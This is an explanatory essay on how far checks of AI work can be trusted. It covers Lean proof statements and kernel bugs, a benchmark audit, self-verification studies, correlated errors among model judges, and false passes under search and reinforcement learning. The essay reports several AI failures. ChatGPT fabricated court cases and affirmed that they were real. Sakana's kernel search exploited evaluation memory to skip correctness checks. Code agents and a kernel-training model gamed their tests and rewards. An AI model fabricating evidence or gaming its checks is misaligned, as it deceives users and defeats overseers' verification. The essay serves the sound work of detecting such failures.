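Lean proofs start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses at most three standard axioms, but people can add their own. Someone who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can then "prove" it by citing that axiom. There are also honest reasons to add an axiom, such as using a published result that would take years to translate into Lean. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, accepts this use but thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard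 to trust.

Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof. An author can outline a long argument, write "sorry" at each unfinished step and prove those steps later. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so a file that compiles may still lack a proof of its main theorem.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Xena Project post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, because Lean's kernel will reject every attempted proof.

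A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose a translator remembers to exclude zero but writes this:

for every n ≥ 3, there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The one-line proof sets a, b and c to 1, which makes the left side 2 and the right side 1. The kernel will correctly accept this proof, which contains no "sorry" and no added axiom. But it shows only that some numbers fail to satisfy Fermat's equation, whereas the theorem is that all of them fail.

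A checked proof severely tests a translation for errors that make the statement false, but hardly tests it for errors that make the statement too easy to prove. In 2026, for example, the company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the formal statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing, because a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that every definition is strict enough, because a definition that accidentally fitted every group would make the theorem true but trivial.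 The length of Axiom's proof makes such a gross error unlikely, but the proof could be nearly as long if a definition were only slightly too loose.

A formal theorem can also carry conditions that the informal one lacks. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a project that translated a large part of the theory of machine learning into Lean. People planned the proofs and Claude wrote them, producing some 30,000 lines in about 500 hours of supervised work. One result uses how steeply a function changes to bound a measure of how unevenly its values are distributed when its inputs are random. The informal version requires the function g to have a continuous derivative with a finite average. The Lean version also requires g² log g² to have a finite average. The extra condition isn't a mistake, since the project set out to expose assumptions that textbooks leave unstated. But anyone who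 cites the formal theorem as support for the textbook version is relying on a slightly narrower result.

How much a reader has to check depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but anyone who knows Lean can read the statement in a minute. By contrast, one attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines of new code.

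Sometimes the informal claim is unclear. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hole inside it gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula was about. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that a formal statement of any truly interesting theorem can never be fully confirmed as correct. This seems too pessimistic, because anyone writing a formal statement has to commit to one definition of a solid, which makes it easier for a critic to find a counterexample such as the picture frame.

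Whether a mismatch matters also depends on which claim the reader wrote down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the two don't correspond. If the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is proved anyway, because one valid proof is enough. But if the two proofs don't correspond, the Lean proof provides no assurance about the written one, which a mathematician would read to reuse the method.

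Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. So no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful for every text, but a reader can still compare one theorem with one formal statement.

### What an audit of Lean problems found

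*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits about 10,000 Lean problems for such errors. The problems come from five collections that researchers use to score AI models, and from variants of those collections. Each problem is a formal statement followed by "sorry", and a model scores by replacing the "sorry" with a proof that the kernel accepts.

Programs searched for suspicious patterns and produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program also certified the fault, for example by finding numbers for which the theorem is false. So a collection can have machine-checked solutions and still contain many bad questions. These figures are not error rates, because the variants repeat many of the same problems and some warnings are false alarms.

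Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's operations have to return a value for every input, so 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, 2 ÷ 0 is 0, and the square root of −1 is 0 for real numbers. A theorem that assumes a − b = 0 may apply whenever a is at most b, not only when they are equal. A program can detect such a subtraction and check for a condition that makes it safe, but it can't determine what the person who wrote the problem meant.

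Other defects came from the translation. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version dropped the second part. Another required a number to be the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the fewest steps after which it repeats. The Lean version ruled out every smaller period, presumably including zero, but every sequence repeats after zero steps. No sequence could meet that condition, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

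Such defects can raise a model's score if a statement is too easy, or lower it if a statement is false, since no model could have earned that point.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found loopholes in how researchers run the evaluations. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three of the proofs reported for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so a reader has to trust Lean's entire compiler as well as the small kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator, a checker that allows only a short list of axioms and forbids some risky shortcuts.

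### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program, and in the summer of 2026 people using AI found several bugs in it. The worst one let the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anyone with such a proof can use it to prove any statement.

Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where such programs could already cheat in cruder ways. The patch came out on 22 July.

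Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it only because the kernel skipped part of its checking for an unusual kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

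Comparator would not have stopped this proof. A restricted checker blocks many ways of cheating, such as adding axioms, before a proof reaches the kernel, but it still relies on the kernel to decide whether the proof is valid. The developers confirm in their notes for Lean 4.32.2 that the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

A second kernel gives a different kind of protection, because a false proof has to get past both programs. Chris Bailey wrote one, called nanoda, independently and in another programming language. Kumar's proof did get past a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura reports that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, rather than the "shared architectural blind spots" that DeMillo and Lipton blame. De Moura also reports that nanoda's bug had already been fixed, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A third kernel, lean4lean,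 did share the official kernel's bug, because that part was ported from the official code.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Nanoda caught all the mistakes from the first round, and the developers fixed them. By the release of Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August, they had fixed two more bugs. Nanoda accepted a bogus proof that exploited one of them but rejected two exploits of the other. A second kernel is therefore very useful but not infallible.

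A mathematician is unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident. Triggering it required sending a specially built definition straight to the kernel, because the software that normally prepares definitions would have caught the fault. The risk is greater when an AI model writes the proof and gets credit for any proof that passes.

The developers have since made rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a project in a sandbox with the official kernel, and with four other kernels if the user asks. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction, assuming that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The compiler that turns con-leche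 into a working program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another language, Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

Adding more kernels still checks a proof against the same formal statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the machine-checked results on a small website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

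### What formal checking has proved

Formal checking has still advanced quickly. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years to translate by hand into Lean's predecessors. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard declined to vouch for it until he had seen the code compile. His own computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many problems, along with a Lean version.

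These results disprove DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers given interesting theorems "will always report *FAILED*". Their other complaint, that a checked proof nobody can read teaches mathematicians little, is still reasonable, but it concerns a different claim. A pass from Lean can establish that a theorem is true without establishing that anyone will learn from the proof.

Formal checking works especially well when the statements are short and similar. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, and asked whether each law implies each of the others. Volunteers and automated tools settled all 22,028,942 questions, and Lean checked every answer, since there were too many contributions for human moderators to review. The questions all have the same form, so a reader who understands how Lean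 expresses one of them knows what to look for in the rest.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence for formal checking, since more than half of the October papers had no code and all three withdrawals have the same cause. But Lean's kernel catches sign errors in proofs that a referee may miss.

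### A procedure for readers

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean-checked mathematics because checking what a Lean project proves is hard for non-experts. He names three things to confirm: the proofs pass the type checker, they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and the formal statements match the informal ones. A reader can turn these into a procedure:

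1. Write the claim in plain words, with all its conditions. "For all positive whole numbers" and "for some positive whole numbers" are different claims, as Fermat's theorem shows.
2. Find the main theorem in the Lean code and read it along with every definition it uses. Definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, have had careful human review, so the project's own definitions deserve most of the time. Someone who can't read Lean can ask an expert who hasn't seen the paper to put the theorem into words, and then compare the two versions.
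3. Compile the code in a sandbox, with current software, and recheck it with a second kernel.
4. List the axioms. Lean has a command for this, which also reveals any "sorry" that the theorem depends on. It is best to run it afresh, since an AI agent that can edit a project may also be able to edit its axiom audit. The three standard axioms are called propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice, and any others need an explanation. A list that has changed since publication isn't necessarily suspicious. Artificial Wasteland found that a new Lean release had added Classical.choice to the lists for eight of its theorems, although nobody had changed the theorems.
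5. Test small cases and look for counterexamples.

Checking small cases requires no knowledge of Lean and can expose errors that predate the translation. One problem in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Setting n to 1 gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The source had swapped x and u. With the formula corrected to u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

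Looking for one example that meets all the theorem's conditions also helps, and would have exposed the impossible condition on the smallest period. A final check is to try the simplest possible proofs of the formal statement. If setting a = b = c = 1 solves a famous problem, the statement is almost certainly wrong.

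## Find out whether the check shares the model's mistakes

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, and his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a court filing. ChatGPT invented several of the decisions that the filing cited, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

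Castel (2023), the judge in the case, describes this exchange in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when it happened. He first suggested that ChatGPT's answer had reassured him, but later claimed he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith and ordered him, a colleague and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

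The second step in judging a check is to trace its result to its source and identify what could cause both the model and the check to make the same mistake. ChatGPT's assurance that Varghese was real came from the same model that had invented the case, so whatever caused the first error could also cause the second. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Because the citation, the assurance and the excerpts all came from ChatGPT, their agreement could not confirm that the case existed, just as buying several copies of the morning paper, in Wittgenstein's example, cannot confirm what it reports.

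Other checks did not depend on ChatGPT. Schwartz looked for the full decision and couldn't find it. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find it either, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic. A clerk can overlook a record, but ChatGPT's fabrication of a case would not cause that mistake.

### Self-critique and sound verifiers

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, a model from 2023, with three kinds of puzzle:

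- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- In graph colouring, the player colours a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour.
- In planning, the player finds a series of permitted moves that reaches a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks (Blocksworld). A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the same problem with unrelated words.

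Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution and then check it in a separate prompt. If GPT-4 accepted the solution, that was the final answer. Otherwise, its criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4's check with a sound verifier, an ordinary program that does the arithmetic, inspects every link or follows the plan move by move. The table gives the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each set-up.

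| | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier names the first error | Verifier, 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four tasks, while the sound verifier improved them on all four. The content of the criticism mattered surprisingly little. In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism. It got the original question again, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. This kept most of the gain, and with 25 attempts the Game of 24 score rose to 42%. Stechly and colleagues rather play down the exception, Blocksworld, where naming the first error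 raised the score from 60% to 87%.

Extra attempts were not enough without the verifier. Taking GPT-4's most common answer out of 15 gave about the same scores as a single attempt.

When GPT-4 checked graph colouring solutions, its main problem was false alarms. It passed only 6.5% of wrong solutions, but it rejected 113 of 118 right ones, and its criticisms often mentioned links that did not exist. The self-correction loop therefore discarded good answers and ended on worse ones.

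### What newer models do

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 still find that many of them are poor at checking themselves. These experiments also make the false passes easier to see. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. Most corrected it less often when it was their own. This gap, which the benchmark calls the blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. Models can often correct the error, since inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after it prompts some of them to do so.

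This is a reason to ask for a review in a new session, as *Cross-Context Review* recommends, so that the model reads the work as if someone else had written it. But a new session doesn't change what the model finds plausible, and a model usually finds its own mistakes plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged wrong answers that it had not produced. It abandoned unrelated answers 99% of the time but plausible ones only 75% of the time.

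*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) found a stronger version of this problem in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. They also judged one another's wrong answers without being told whose they were, and every model was more likely to accept its own than another model's. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again hardly helped, because the new answer repeated the error, or was compatible with it, 79.0% of the time.

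*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of self-checking with an outside check. Small models solved each mathematics problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker judged which were sound; otherwise the majority answer stood. When the small models did the checking, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points on three sets of problems, compared with taking the majority answer, though the smallest fall could be chance. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked the same answers with the same prompt, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points.

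The self-checks often quoted the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The model copied this condition correctly but approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the share of right answers that pass a check with the share of wrong answers that pass. On school mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.6 for the self-check and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. If an answer starts with a 70% chance of being right, passing the self-check raises that to about 79%, while passing the gpt-oss-120b check raises it to about 99%. The larger model was both more capable and trained by a different company, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from independence.

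*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to verify solutions makes them much more accurate at judging their own work. This should help a model notice slips in its reasoning, but it seems less likely to help with a false fact, since a model that believes Varghese exists has nothing in its reasoning to correct.

A model that keeps giving the same answer may be repeating the same mistake. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, small models answered each problem from an Indian engineering entrance exam four times. They gave the same answer all four times on about a tenth of the problems, and 46.2% of those answers were wrong. The procedure called the outside checker only when the four answers disagreed, so none of these mistakes were checked.

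### Why nine judges can be worth two

One remedy is to ask several different models and take a majority vote. The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters answering a yes-or-no question are equally accurate, are each right more than half the time, and make errors independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. With nine such voters who are each right 68% of the time, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. With 99, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

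In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether this holds for panels of language models. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

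For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. φ is 0 if the two judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes. Suppose there are n judges, the variance of each judge's errors is σ², and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of the panel's average error is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of φσ², all divided by n²:

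variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ)

For m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would average out their errors equally well:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help. Five are worth about 1.95 independent judges, and even a thousand with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6, because the formula approaches 1/φ as n grows.

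The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. This is better than the panel's overall accuracy, so unanimity is still evidence that a label is correct. But it is far weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, who would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of such items instead of 9.1%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right just 63.1% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning that the majority label may be wrong.

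Some questions are hard for everyone, which alone would make errors coincide. Kohli accounted for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The annotators' errors also coincided, though less than the panel's. By a rough estimate, ten annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, depending on the set of sentences.

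Changing the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, because pairs from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude and Gemini.

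The study's weakest point is its answer key. When people disagree about a sentence, the most common label may be a matter of taste, and nine models that reject it may not be wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was worth only 1.99 votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses, where the right answers were clearer.

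### Better models share more errors

The same pattern appears across hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

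Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models look as if they shared errors, because they would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Neither explanation seems likely to account for the whole effect.

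These correlations make agreement between two models weaker evidence that their answer is right. Suppose each model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.391, as on Kohli's panel, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both err, as Kim and colleagues found. They will then both be right on 57% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 10%, so an answer they agree on has an 85% chance of being right.

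Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake.

Other kinds of task give similar results:

- **Forecasting.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but typical figures for human forecasters are between 0.1 and 0.3.
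- **Marking against a rubric.** Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared recent language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no text. They expected such a different design to err in different places. But on Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% if their errors had been unrelated.

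The last figure probably overstates the problem, since the human raters had disagreed about most of those items. But switching to each company's more expensive model barely changed the figure.

### When a second model still helps

A second model can share many of the first one's errors and still check its work better than the first model can. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by a model from another family often helps more than self-checking. As models get stronger, they get worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families. This is compatible with the results on shared errors. An error correlation of 0.39 is bad for a panel that is supposed to be independent, but the correlation between two copies of the same model is likely to be higher.

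Choosing another company's model may not add much variety, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little diversity to exploit. Giving the second model something the first lacked is usually more useful.

Using a source document can make a check less likely to share the model's mistakes. A model that checks from memory whether the court case Varghese exists can make the same mistake as ChatGPT, which invented it. A model that has the relevant volume of court reports open only needs to find the cited page, which contains a different case. It may still misread the page, but that mistake has little to do with why ChatGPT invented the case.

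GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own arithmetic in the Game of 24. A model that passes the expression to a calculator and reports the result no longer depends on its own arithmetic, though it still has to enter the right expression.

The second model can also be given an easier question. Jin and colleagues had a model answer a medical question about an image, then answer it again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differed, the model identified a visible feature that would decide between them. For example, if one answer put a shadow in the left lung and the other put it in the right, the new question would be which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model then looked at the image and answered only the new question, without seeing either earlier answer. Its observation decided whether the original answer stood.

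This check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The result is modest, partly because the method works only if the second attempt differs from the first. But all the models were small, and the check used no outside information, so the improvement came entirely from asking a narrower question.

### Questions to ask about a second opinion

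Users can seldom measure how strongly a model's errors correlate with a check's, but they can look for the main reasons the two might err together.

- **Did they learn from the same data?** Two models from one company probably did, and different companies' models may have too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second model of Jev's kind, Perplexity's Decider, whose published training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a close relative of one of the language models they compared it with. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so it is safer to assume some overlap and to look for a check that doesn't rely on a model's memory. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have entered each citation.
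- **Do they rely on the same sources?** Two models that search the web may find the same mistaken article, or two articles that copied it. Ask each model for its sources and follow them back to the original record. If both trails end at one page, there is one piece of evidence.
- **Did they get the same prompt?** Schwartz asked ChatGPT to provide case law in support of his argument, which invites any model to find some. A second model with the same prompt would have been under the same pressure. A wrong date or a missing condition in a prompt will likewise mislead both models. Write the second question afresh from the original material, and make it neutral: "Have courts accepted this argument, rejected it or not considered it?"
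- **Did the check see the first answer?** A plausible answer can sway whoever reads it, so get the second model's answer first and then compare the two. If they differ, look for evidence that would settle the matter instead of asking a third model to break the tie. If they agree, the answer is somewhat more likely to be right, but both models may still be missing the same fact.

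## Allow for selection and training against the check

Most of the answers a check passes can be wrong even if it tests the right claim and shares none of the model's mistakes. This happens when the model is seldom right but tries many times, or when its developers have trained it to pass the check. The third step in judging a check is therefore to ask how many attempts the model made and whether it learned from the results.

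### How many passing answers are right

Call the share of attempts that are right p, and the share of wrong attempts that pass f. If the check accepts every right answer, then right answers that pass make up a share p of all attempts, and false passes make up a share f × (1 − p). So:

share of passing answers that are right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a check that passes 5% of wrong answers.

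| Of 1,000 attempts | If 10% are right | If 1% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, which all pass | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 69% | 17% |

The check is equally good in both columns. People make hundreds of attempts mainly on problems that a model rarely solves, so the last column is often closer to their situation.

Trying again until something passes does not raise the share. Each new attempt is as likely as the last one to be right, and as likely to be a false pass. If q is the chance that any one attempt passes, the first pass may come on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on. The chance that it is right is

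p + (1 − q)p + (1 − q)²p + … = p/q

which is the same share as before. What does rise is the chance of ending up with something that passed. If 1% of attempts are right, a single attempt produces a false pass about 5% of the time. Someone who allows up to 50 attempts ends with a false pass 79% of the time, a right answer 16% of the time, and nothing 5% of the time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues that false passes put a ceiling on this kind of resampling, however much computing power people spend on it.

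The number of attempts is still useful because it indicates how hard the question was for the model. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly on 50% of attempts and hard ones on 1%, and a user asks equal numbers of each. An answer that passes on the first attempt has an 87% chance of being right. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the chance is only 18%, because the question is almost certainly a hard one.

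All this assumes that the model makes each attempt without learning from the last. A coding agent usually sees which tests failed, edits its program and runs them again, so its remaining errors can increasingly be ones the tests miss. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes experiments in which agents repeatedly revised code using its score on public tasks, while the researchers kept other tasks hidden. The share of cases in which the public score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks increased from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100.

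### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Many searches keep the highest-scoring answer instead of the first one that passes, which makes false passes more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 programs pass a correctness test, but ten of them (1%) are false passes that skip the work. Skipping the work makes a program very fast, so a search for the fastest program will pick one of those ten.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that searched in this way for kernels that would run faster than PyTorch's. A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip, and PyTorch is a standard machine-learning library. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes the search. In each round, language models proposed four kernels, and a program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the ones that matched. Up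 to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, then went into a later prompt as examples to improve on.

Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of 50 times or more on a few. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. The company also released more than 17,000 kernels, which it called verified.

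Outsiders could test the code because Sakana had released it, and they could not confirm the speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels with finding the flaw. Within days, Sakana explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness" (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluation and promised to revise the paper.

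Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that supplied Sakana's tasks, describes a trick of this kind, in which the kernel does nothing. The evaluation code reads the kernel's output from the same region of memory that PyTorch used, which still holds PyTorch's answer, so it compares the right answer with itself.

Sakana's follow-up that September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. So the system could make code faster, but by much less than its scores suggested.

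*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how other researchers screened Sakana's archive to compare their own kernels with it. For each problem, they took the fastest kernel, rejected it if a detector classed it as gaming the benchmark, and moved on to the next fastest until one passed. This was much better than using the archive unscreened. But the search starts with the most suspicious kernels and stops at the first one that passes, so the detector has many chances to miss a kernel that games the benchmark.

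### Training on the check's verdicts

A search picks among the answers that a model already gives, whereas training changes which answers it gives. Training that uses a check's verdicts as rewards, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is now a standard way to teach models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each one scores 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* sets out the usual next step, which is to compute an "advantage" for each answer:

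advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers in a group of eight pass, each has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. A wrong answer that passes gets the same 1.73 as a right one. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

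A false-pass rate measured before training may therefore be badly out of date afterwards. If a model is right 10% of the time and the check passes 5% of wrong answers, 69% of passing answers are right. If training then teaches the model to write wrong answers that pass, and half of its wrong answers now do, that share falls to 18%, even though neither the check nor the model's accuracy has changed.

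Models can learn very simple tricks. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels. Some of the model's programs copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace, and earned a reward because the copy was correct and ran at exactly the reference speed. Others wrapped a broken kernel in code that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any program that contained "try" or "except", the Python commands for handling errors. This closed the loophole but also penalized legitimate programs that handle errors.

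### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

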